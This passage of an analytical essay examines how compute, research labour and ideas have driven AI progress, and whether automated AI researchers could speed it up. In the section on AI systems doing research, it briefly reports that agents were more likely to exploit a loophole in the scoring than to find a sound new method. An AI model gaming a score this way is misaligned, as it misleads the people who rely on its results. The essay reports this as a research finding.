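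The second experiment compared transformers with LSTMs of increasing size. As is standard, the team subtracted the part of the loss that no model can remove, which it set at 1.9. The remaining loss fell with compute *C* as *C*⁻⁰·⁰⁹³ for the modern transformer and as *C*⁻⁰·⁰⁶⁷ for the LSTM. To match the transformer's loss, the LSTM's compute must grow as the transformer's compute raised to the power 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39. Each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute therefore multiplies its compute advantage by 10⁰·³⁹, or about 2.4. Within the tested range, the advantage grew from 7.9 to 29 times.

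Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their estimate of a typical large budget in 2023, gives three factors:

- 352 for replacing LSTMs with the early transformer
- 3.7 for replacing Kaplan's scaling rule with Hoffmann's
- 2.6 for everything whose gain doesn't depend on scale

Multiplied together, these factors come to about 3,360. The first two account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, which is the natural scale for factors that multiply.

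The small runs are solid evidence that the advantage grows with compute, but the total is much less certain. The team ran its final experiments in three days on eight GPUs, with models of at most 29 million parameters, and extrapolated the results across about five orders of magnitude. If the true difference between the two exponents is up to 25% smaller or larger than estimated, the total could be from 485 to 35,860, even with the curves fixed at a compute level the team measured. Epoch AI described a similar extrapolation in the paper's first version as heroic. Few people have tried to scale LSTMs since 2017, so better settings might narrow the gap. The experiments also used passages of only 128 tokens, and longer ones would probably favor transformers.

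### Other estimates of the transformer's advantage

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) puts the transformer's gain in compute efficiency at 20 to 50 times. The figures come from the 2017 transformer paper's comparison with ensembles of ConvS2S, a convolutional translator. In an ensemble, several trained networks translate together, so it takes several times as much compute to train as one network. Compared with a single ConvS2S network, the base transformer used about a third of the compute for German, and the big one less than a sixth for French. Both also translated better, so the true gains were more than 3 and 6 times, but the evidence for 20 to 50 is weak.

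The experiments that Sanderson and colleagues ran themselves are more informative. The team added published improvements to small GPT-2-style models and counted how many training steps each version needed to match the unmodified model. A gain below 1 means the modified model needed more compute than the unmodified one. In sparse attention, each token attends to only some of the earlier tokens.

| Modification | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
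|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The paper calls the first three changes "compute-independent" because they help at both model sizes, and the last two "compute-dependent" because they harm the small model but do almost no harm to the larger one. These labels fit only loosely. The combined gain from the first three fell by half when the model roughly doubled in size, and two sizes are too few to establish a trend. The larger models with multi-query or sparse attention also ended with a lower loss than the unmodified one, so by the paper's definition their gain should be at least 1. Still, the experiment shows how a laboratory with little computing power could reject an idea that would have worked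 at a larger scale.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used statistics instead of experiments. They fitted Hoffmann's formula, with one addition, to published results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. The modified formula multiplies each model's parameter count and amount of training text by a factor that grows exponentially with publication date, which represents progress in methods. The fit implied that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. The 95% interval was roughly 5 to 14 months, but the published version gives a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months.

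The estimated gain from the transformer is 7.2-fold, with a range of 3.3 to 45.7. Extending the eight-month trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold gain from all improvements in methods combined. Training compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so it contributed just under 60% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale. In a second calculation, which averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could have been added, compute accounts for 60 to 95% of the improvement in performance and methods account for 5 to 40%.

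| Study | Evidence | Transformer's compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small training runs | 7.9 to 29 (modern version), 352 when extrapolated to 2023 (early version) |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Published translation results | 20 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues | Statistical fit to 231 models | 7.2 (3.3 to 45.7) |

All three find a large gain, but their estimates differ, partly because they measure it at different scales and against different alternatives. The statistical fit treats the transformer's advantage as a fixed percentage reduction in loss, so it can't detect an exponent that differs between designs. It also assumes that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given date. In Epoch AI's later review, a member of the same team concedes that dropping this assumption could make the estimated rate of progress as much as nine times slower.

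### What counts as an idea

If the transformer's advantage grows with compute, there is no single answer to whether compute or ideas contributed more. Suppose that a laboratory switches from LSTMs to transformers in 2018, then changes nothing except its compute, which it increases tenfold over the next few years. Its models pull further ahead of LSTMs trained with the same compute. Measured against an LSTM baseline, this looks like steady progress in methods, even though the laboratory used no new ideas after 2018.

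Gundlach and colleagues show how much the growth in efficiency depends on the choice of baseline. They imagine a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers. The models' efficiency gain over LSTMs grows 63% a year, but their gain over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two, so its growth rate is zero.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes uses this argument to dispute the eight-month halving time. He thinks the core learning method has gained from the transformer itself, the Chinchilla correction and perhaps another tenfold improvement in efficiency since 2018, or about 30% a year. He separates these gains from work that makes long texts practical or improves the training data, and from work such as RLHF and reasoning training, which changes what a model can do but doesn't translate into efficiency.

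The category Byrnes calls optimizations is the hardest to credit to either computing power or ideas. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the traffic between them cuts the share of nominal speed it achieves from 60% to 40%. Its engineers then find ways to restore it to 60%. An outsider would see more compute and unchanged methods, although the extra chips would have been much less useful without the engineers' ideas. Byrnes suspects that some company estimates count such work twice, once as better methods and once as more compute.

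Byrnes checks his account against nanochat, a small language model by Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training nanochat costs $73, while training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, so the cost fell by a factor of about 600 in seven years. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware explains a factor of 6, better learning methods 5, optimizations 2.5 and better data 8. He chose these factors so that they multiply to 600, but experiments with small models do support his view that the core method has improved slowly. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* measured a 1.24-fold gain per year from model designs between 2019 and 2025, and a 1.57-fold gain per year from designs and data together.

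Training GPT-3 on AlexNet's graphics cards would have taken 2,600 years, and a tenfold speedup would have cut that only to 260. For the largest models, no set of improvements to the transformer could have replaced the growth in hardware.

### The compute needed to find an idea

An idea may take little compute to test even if it only becomes valuable on large machines. Barnett added up the compute for the experiments behind the 36 techniques in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For half of the techniques, the experiments in the original paper took no more compute than training GPT-2. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone would probably not slow progress in methods much.

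| Technique | Year | Compute for the paper's experiments (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | 2015 | 9 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10¹⁹ |
| RMSNorm | 2019 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| Grouped-query attention | 2023 | 1.9 × 10²¹ |
| Chinchilla scaling rule | 2022 | 1.05 × 10²³ |
| DeepSeek's mixture of experts | 2024 | 1.2 × 10²³ |
| DeepSeek's multi-token prediction | 2024 | 1.7 × 10²³ |

The half that pass this test include nine techniques whose experiments took almost no compute. Most of these nine divide a training run among many chips. Engineers could test them in a few training steps instead of a full run, but those steps required a large cluster. One such experiment ran on hardware with more than 5,000 times the nominal speed of the transformer team's eight GPUs. Barnett also considers a hardware limit equal to eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. By his figures, only about a third of the 36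 techniques satisfy both limits. The techniques that exceed only the hardware limit would have had little use without big clusters, since nobody needs to divide a model that fits on one machine.

The figures also leave out failed experiments. The transformer paper's 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP covers only the runs the team reported. One machine with eight P100s, running continuously for the twelve-week sprint, would have performed about 5.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, nearly 14 times as much. The team's actual use isn't public, so this only illustrates how far a paper's total can fall short of the computing a project used.

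Earlier research is also missing. Before the transformer, Britz and colleagues spent over 250,000 GPU-hours comparing designs for recurrent translators. At the transformer paper's estimated speed for GPUs of that generation, this comes to about 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly 60 times the transformer paper's total and more than GPT-2's training run. The transformer's inventors didn't need all of those results, but they benefited from years of such comparisons. A group that had only ever had as much compute as GPT-2's training run used would have known much less about what to try.

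Barnett acknowledges these gaps but notes that his totals can also overstate the minimum compute each discovery required. Researchers used the compute they had, and with less they would probably have run smaller experiments and stopped bad ones sooner. Still, among the techniques that needed a measurable amount of compute, the amount used for experiments grew by a factor of about 2.5 each year.

Larger machines may also make good ideas easier to recognise. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* imagines a world in which nobody had found the transformer by 2026. A clumsy first version might lose nine-tenths of the transformer's advantage over an LSTM. If the full advantage were 1,000-fold, that version would still beat the LSTM by a factor of 100. At the smallest scale in Gundlach's experiments, where the full advantage is 7.9-fold, the same loss would leave it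 slightly behind the LSTM, and its inventor might well give up on it.

This helps explain how compute could set the pace even for ideas that need little of it. The explanation works less well for ideas whose value doesn't depend on scale. Dropout and the other methods in Karpathy's rerun improved even the tiny network of 1989, yet researchers took decades to find them all. The explanation also depends on someone running the experiment. The error in Kaplan's rule became more expensive as models grew, but several laboratories kept training on about as much text as GPT-3 used.

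### Simultaneous discovery

When several people independently make the same discovery at about the same time, something newly available to all of them probably made it possible. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such inventions and discoveries, including calculus and the theory of natural selection, and asked whether inventions are inevitable. The sociologist Robert Merton studied 264 cases with Elinor Barber and argued in 1961 that multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science. He thought many discoveries have a single discoverer only because publication stopped others who were on the way to the same result.

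In deep learning, separate groups have often reached similar ideas at about the same time. Two groups published designs similar to attention within two months of Bahdanau's paper. Highway connections and residual connections appeared seven months apart. Rosenfeld's and Kaplan's groups worked on scaling laws at the same time, and three groups presented pretrained language models in the first half of 2018. If any one of these groups had not existed, progress would probably have been delayed by months rather than years.

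Simultaneous discoveries sometimes followed new ideas rather than new chips. The pretrained language models of early 2018 could have run on hardware from 2016. Their builders drew on the same recent papers and could see that pretraining had begun to work. Simultaneous discovery suggests that ideas depend on earlier knowledge, but it can't show whether the last requirement to be met was more compute or another idea.

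Multiple discovery is also weaker evidence of inevitability than it looks. Of Merton's 264 cases, 179 had two discoverers and 51 had three, a ratio of 3.5 to 1. In 1979 the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton argued that chance could produce such proportions. If each idea gets one discoverer on average over some period, and discoveries happen independently, then 26% of ideas have two or more discoverers, with about three pairs for every triple, which is close to Merton's ratio. Another 37% have exactly one, and the last 37% have none. Multiple discoveries can therefore be common even when everyone misses many other ideas, which a list of discoveries can't include. Direct preference optimization may have been one of these missed ideas for most of its 44 months.

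### A world without transformers

In late 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, debated whether AI advances smoothly or in jumps. One commenter on the debate used the transformer as a test case. He argued that without it, the large language models of 2020 and 2021 would not exist and the field would have plateaued with recurrent networks. He thought this was obvious, because no recurrent network had appeared that improved with scale as transformers did.

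Christiano replied that looking is not enough, because the outcome depends on what other researchers would have tried instead. Once the transformer worked, most researchers had little reason to keep improving its rivals. He also asked what the imagined world lacks. By 2017 attention was already popular in LSTM translators. A world in which nobody noticed attention is very different from one in which people used it widely but had not yet applied it within a single text without a recurrent network.

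In the second world, the missing step is small. In June 2016, Parikh's group had compared sentences without using recurrence, and Gehring's had combined convolutions with attention a month before the transformer appeared. *You Could've Invented Transformers* describes an imaginary route to the transformer in which each step fixes a weakness of the one before. The route starts with counts of word sequences and goes through convolutions whose weights depend on the input. According to the essay, the real discovery took a huge amount of trial and error, and the move from these convolutions to self-attention is the trickiest step. Some of the steps, such as a network called MLP-Mixer, date from after 2017. The sketch shows that the design makes sense in hindsight, but not that researchers would soon have found it.

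Without the transformer, the extra computing power needed would have grown quickly with scale. In 2018 an LSTM translator could match it on German with about 1.7 times as many GPU-hours. Extrapolated to GPT-3's scale, the ratio is at least 77, which nobody could have afforded in 2020. Laboratories would have had a strong reason to look for another architecture, and the people who had built the convolutional translators were already working on the same problem. A delay of a year or two in reaching GPT-3 therefore seems more likely than a lasting plateau. If nobody had found attention either, the delay could have been much longer.

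## How much of the delay faster researchers could remove

In the earlier chains, after the prerequisites were ready, researchers spent time thinking, writing code, waiting for training runs and winning over colleagues. Some of the wait for prerequisites was for human work, such as labelling photographs, that more people could have finished sooner.

| Cause of delay | Example | Would faster thinking help? | Would more people help? | Would more chips help? |
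|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding an idea | Attention | Yes | Partly | Sometimes, by making trials cheap |
| Writing code | AlexNet's program for two GPUs | Yes | Partly | No |
| Running experiments | The transformer team's 12-hour runs | Only by choosing better runs | Only by choosing better runs | Partly |
| Waiting for a new chip | The V100, for GPT-3 | Hardly | Hardly | Sometimes, by using more old ones |
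| Collecting data from people | ImageNet's labels | Hardly | Yes | No |
| Training a base model | GPT-3, for ChatGPT | Hardly | Hardly | Partly |
| Persuading others | Uszkoreit's search for collaborators | A little | A little | Sometimes, by paying for a convincing test |

Extra chips let a team run more experiments at once, but they shorten a single run only as far as the software can split it among them. A few delays would be just as long even with all three remedies. OpenAI's filter for GPT-3's training text relied on a decade of Reddit votes, and adding researchers would not have made those votes accumulate faster.

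The five researchers Forethought interviewed in March 2024 drew similar distinctions when they imagined a company with 30 copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. Most of them said the main remaining limit would be how long experiments take to run. Small experiments would speed up a lot, because coding them takes most of the time. Large ones would speed up less, partly because teams already remove most bugs at small scale. One interviewee doubted that small experiments could always replace large ones, and suggested that RLHF might not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2 at all. Ziegler's group did get RLHF to work on GPT-2, at least for style.

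### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share. The same arithmetic applies to research. If a fraction *p* of a chain's calendar time runs *s* times faster and the rest keeps its old pace, the whole chain speeds up by a factor of

1 / [(1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*]

If the work that takes up 60% of the time becomes ten times faster, the overall speedup is 1/(0.4 + 0.06), or about 2.2. Even if that work took no time, the other 40% would remain, so the speedup can't exceed 1/0.4 = 2.5.

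The strict count for reasoning models has this split, with 12 months of waiting for GPT-4 and 18 months after readiness. Working ten times faster during those 18 months would have cut the total from 30 months to 13.8. If half of those 18 months went on training runs that faster thinking could not shorten, the total would have fallen only to 21.9 months, a speedup of 1.4 times.

Amdahl's law assumes that the shares stay fixed, but faster researchers can change them, for example by finding a route that skips a prerequisite. If better methods had made Google's Minerva, released in June 2022, a good enough base model for reasoning training, the wait would have shrunk from 12 months to three, and the limit on the speedup would have risen from 2.5 times to ten times.

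Faster researchers may also be delayed by things that never held up slower ones. For the strict count of GPT-3, which includes four months of waiting out of 55, the formula predicts that ten times faster work would have shortened the chain to about nine months. With the V100's release date fixed, the figure is about 27 months instead. Researchers would have spent most of those months waiting for the chip, which at the historical pace arrived long before anyone was ready to train GPT-3 on it.

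### Many researchers at once

A company can run as many copies of an AI researcher as its chips allow, so automation may increase the number of researchers even more than their speed. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that economists' standard models overestimate how much the extra researchers would speed up progress. The models assume that each doubling of research effort speeds up progress by a constant proportion, without limit. But a second team that repeats the first team's research adds no new ideas, whereas a second identical factory doubles the output of robots. And no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, build and test improvements over several rounds.

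Trammell names two obstacles in AI research. First, experiments have serial depth, meaning some calculations can't start until others finish. More chips let researchers run more experiments at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, shortens each one. Second, researchers have to coordinate by avoiding duplicate work, learning from each other's results and combining them. He calls anything that eases these problems "parallelization technology". At Anthropic, for example, teams of Claude research agents share findings on a forum and store copies of their code for one another.

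Progress after full automation then depends on how fast this technology improves. If it keeps up with the number of AI researchers, progress accelerates as the standard models predict. If it improves more slowly than the number of researchers grows, but faster than the technology they are working on, progress still accelerates, but less sharply. If it only keeps pace with ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it climb indefinitely. Trammell expects a large initial jump, because copies of an AI system can share code and records without years of training. But copies also share biases, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

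He proposes measuring the limit by giving growing groups of AI agents the same research problem. Some later experiments come close to this. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), 20 agents working independently achieved 60% to 94% of the gain that about 100 achieved. The gains levelled off later when agents communicated. Between 10 and 20 agents, each extra agent added 1.27% to the score when agents worked in teams and 0.64% when they worked alone.

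*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) compared four parallel agents with one. The four did better on three of four tasks, by 21% in one case, but no better on the task most relevant here, which was to improve the training of a small language model. Progress still flattened when the agents could communicate. On one task, a team whose agents periodically discarded their session histories finished 15% ahead of agents working separately, so a simple change in organisation can raise the limit somewhat. The experiments were short and covered narrow problems, so they provide little evidence about a laboratory with thousands of agents and many questions to divide among them.

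### The slow company

Greenblatt and Lifland reason from their imagined slow company to an automated one, which has more and faster researchers but the same total compute. Their argument depends on added labour speeding up progress roughly as much as removing labour slows it down, so they look for reasons why adding it might matter less.

They cut the slow company's staff by a factor of five but raise the automated company's by a factor of fifty, because work is harder to divide among more people. If output grows as staff to the power 0.7 below the normal size and 0.3 above it, the cut and the increase each change output about threefold. They also consider whether faster thinking might stop helping at speeds above ours. Researchers fifty times slower than us could ask the same question about their own speed, and to them we would be the automated company. Without specific evidence, there is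 little reason to expect the returns to run out at our speed.

The thought experiment may exaggerate the value of speed, though, because part of the slow company's imagined failure probably comes from having too many chips for its staff. To use its compute within a week, the company would need 500 million Nvidia H100 chips, or over 600,000 for each of its 800 employees. Nobody knows how to run a laboratory that way, and large training runs normally take longer than a week. Greenblatt and Lifland ask readers to ignore such practical problems, but that is hard to do when judging by intuition.

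### Compute as a bottleneck

The most common objection to large speed-ups is that researchers have to run experiments to learn what works, and experiments need chips. Tom Davidson sets out a mathematical version in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). It borrows a formula that economists use for labour and machinery:

pace of progress = [½*C*ʳ + ½*L*ʳ]^(1/*r*)

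*C* is compute and *L* is research labour, both relative to today. The number *r* describes how easily one can replace the other. When *r* is zero, each can replace the other fairly well. The more negative *r* is, the more a shortage of one limits the value of the other. If *r* is −1 and compute stays fixed, the formula becomes 1/(½ + ½/*L*), which is Amdahl's law with half of the work speeding up.

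This table shows how much faster progress would be with more labour and the same compute.

| *r* | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |

Estimates for other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15. Epoch AI had used −0.4, based on American manufacturing. That value would limit progress to about six times its present pace. The choice of value makes little difference to the speed-up from a tenfold increase in labour, but a large difference for a thousandfold increase. The interviewees guessed that 900 times the labour would give a speed-up of between 2 and 20 times, which covers most of the range in the table.

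Davidson doubts that the manufacturing figures apply. They come from cases where the ratio of labour to machinery varied only about twofold, and they measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Over longer periods the estimates move closer to zero, perhaps because firms reorganise around whatever they have plenty of, and AI researchers might reorganise within weeks. More efficient methods also let a laboratory run more experiments on the same chips, and some improvements need few large experiments. Davidson puts *r* between −0.2 and 0. In that range, compute would become a serious limit only after research had sped up a lot. He describes the work as a rough note, and the range rests mainly on his judgement of what speeds are plausible.

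Greenblatt and Lifland also argue from history. Research compute grew by over seven orders of magnitude between AlexNet and 2025, while the number of researchers grew far less. If research worked well only within a narrow range of compute-to-researcher ratios, a shortage of researchers should have made most of that compute useless. This counts against a very tight bottleneck, but less strongly than it seems to. Steady progress doesn't rule out a bottleneck, because a bottleneck limits the pace of progress without stopping it. Laboratories also had over a decade to adapt to growing chip supplies, whereas automation could multiply their labour within months.

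A sceptic can also reply that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter. Davidson points out that the number of these the world could run fell each year over the past decade, because the largest runs grew faster than the total supply of AI chips, yet methods kept improving. His reply holds if smaller experiments predict results in larger models. They often do, but in Sanderson's tests multi-query attention clearly harmed a small model and made little difference to one about twice the size.

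Data from AI companies have not settled whether labour can replace compute in AI research. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) used figures from four leading firms between 2014 and 2024. In its basic model, labour replaces compute easily. In a second model, which accounts for experiments growing with the largest training runs, labour can hardly replace compute. The data on research compute and wages were also limited.

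Running AI researchers also takes chips. Greenblatt and Lifland assume that their automated company uses a fifth of its compute for this. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats compute for running AI researchers, compute for their experiments and compute for training the final model as separate possible shortages, along with human labour and data.

In *Discovered, Not Designed*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues at Meta (2026) tested whether small experiments can stand in for large ones. They had a language model repeatedly edit the design and training code of a 185-million-parameter language model. One search trained every candidate on the full dataset and completed 14 rounds of changes. Another used 2% to 5% of the data for most trials and completed 100 rounds with the same total compute. The full-data search improved accuracy by at most 0.92% and produced no design that met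 the success criteria set in advance. The small-data search improved it by up to 2.48% and produced 13 designs that met them. The researchers therefore got more out of the same compute by planning their experiments better. But each search still took thousands of GPU-hours, and the model was only about a thousandth the size of GPT-3.

### AI systems that do research

AI has most visibly reduced the delay from coding. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, according to a company account that Nolan (2026) reported in June. People still had to choose the experiments and wait for them to finish, so research there did not necessarily become five times faster.

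Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, from August 2026, tested how well AI systems run experiments on their own. The company gave 18 models a program for training a 124-million-parameter network and asked them to get the network to a set loss in as few training steps as possible. The models had eight H200 GPUs and no internet access. The starting program took 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got down to 3,010 steps after a day and 2,726 after almost nine days, closing 82% of the gap to the human record. GPT-5.5, released earlier, closed 8%.

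Most of the models found similar ideas, but the best ones tested their ideas differently. They repeated borderline experiments, went back to ideas that had failed under an earlier setup and removed parts that no longer helped. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. Fable 5's run aimed to improve the training of a network a twelfth the size of GPT-2. At 30% of their nominal speed, the GPUs in that run could have performed about 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, nearly twice the estimate for training GPT-2. Automated research of this kind saves human time but still uses a lot of compute.

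Open-ended questions proved harder. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the research questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 in credits for each project. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote those papers graded the results 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. The graders knew that an AI had written the results, which may have influenced the grades, but the logs also show that the agents lacked judgement more than time or money. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with over half of their credits unspent. When reviews pointed out weak experiments, the agents mostly added caveats. A second system, built on GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways.

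*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about novelty. Across 252 solutions to AI engineering problems, agents mostly combined established techniques. When they tried something else, they were more likely to exploit a loophole in the scoring than to find a new method that held up. Combining known techniques can still matter a great deal. The transformer, for example, consisted largely of techniques that had already been published.

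### Rediscovering past advances

One way to test whether AI researchers could have shortened the historical chains is to train a model only on text written before an advance and ask it to make that advance. For the transformer, the training text would have to end before June 2017. Existing tests approximate this in different ways.

*Reconstruction* (Chen, Fei and colleagues, 2026) showed models the earlier papers that a new paper cites and asked for five guesses at its main idea. On 120 machine learning papers, models working alone guessed right 3.4% to 8.2% of the time, as judged by other models. When four models reviewed one another's guesses and picked the best, the figure rose to 22.9%. It was still 19.7% for papers that appeared after the models' training data ended, so memory can't explain most of the successes. For about 40% of the papers, at least one of the five guesses was right.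 But the references gave the models a strong hint, because someone who already had the idea chose them.

Agents that can run experiments recover more of a paper's findings when they are also given its question. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave groups of six agents the main questions of three recent papers and withheld the results. The agents recovered 62.7% of the findings on average, against 15.4% for a more centralised system from OpenAI. They did worst, at 41.9%, on the project that required them to train their own networks. On two other questions, which had no target paper, some of their findings closely matched work that people published after the models' training data ended. However, the original researchers also had to choose their questions, and for the transformer this took much of the time.

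In any test of this kind, agents may remember the answers from their training data. *FIRE-Bench* (2026) found that agents did not consistently do better on papers published before their training data ended, which suggests that they were not simply recalling the answers. But *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that information can still leak in indirectly and that unsolved problems are a stronger test.

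In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) instead trained models to forget classic computer science algorithms, then asked them to solve the problems those algorithms solve. The models failed to recover nearly half of the algorithms, and did best on those with a simple central idea. The method doesn't guarantee that a model has forgotten everything, so the true recovery rate may be lower.

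A model that never saw the later text avoids this problem, but it also has far less to learn from. *Introducing talkie* describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on text from before 1931 and tested on whether it could learn to program from a few examples in the prompt. The model wrote only one-line programs and small variations on the examples. In its best case, it was shown how to encode a simple cipher and worked out how to decode it by changing a plus sign to a minus.
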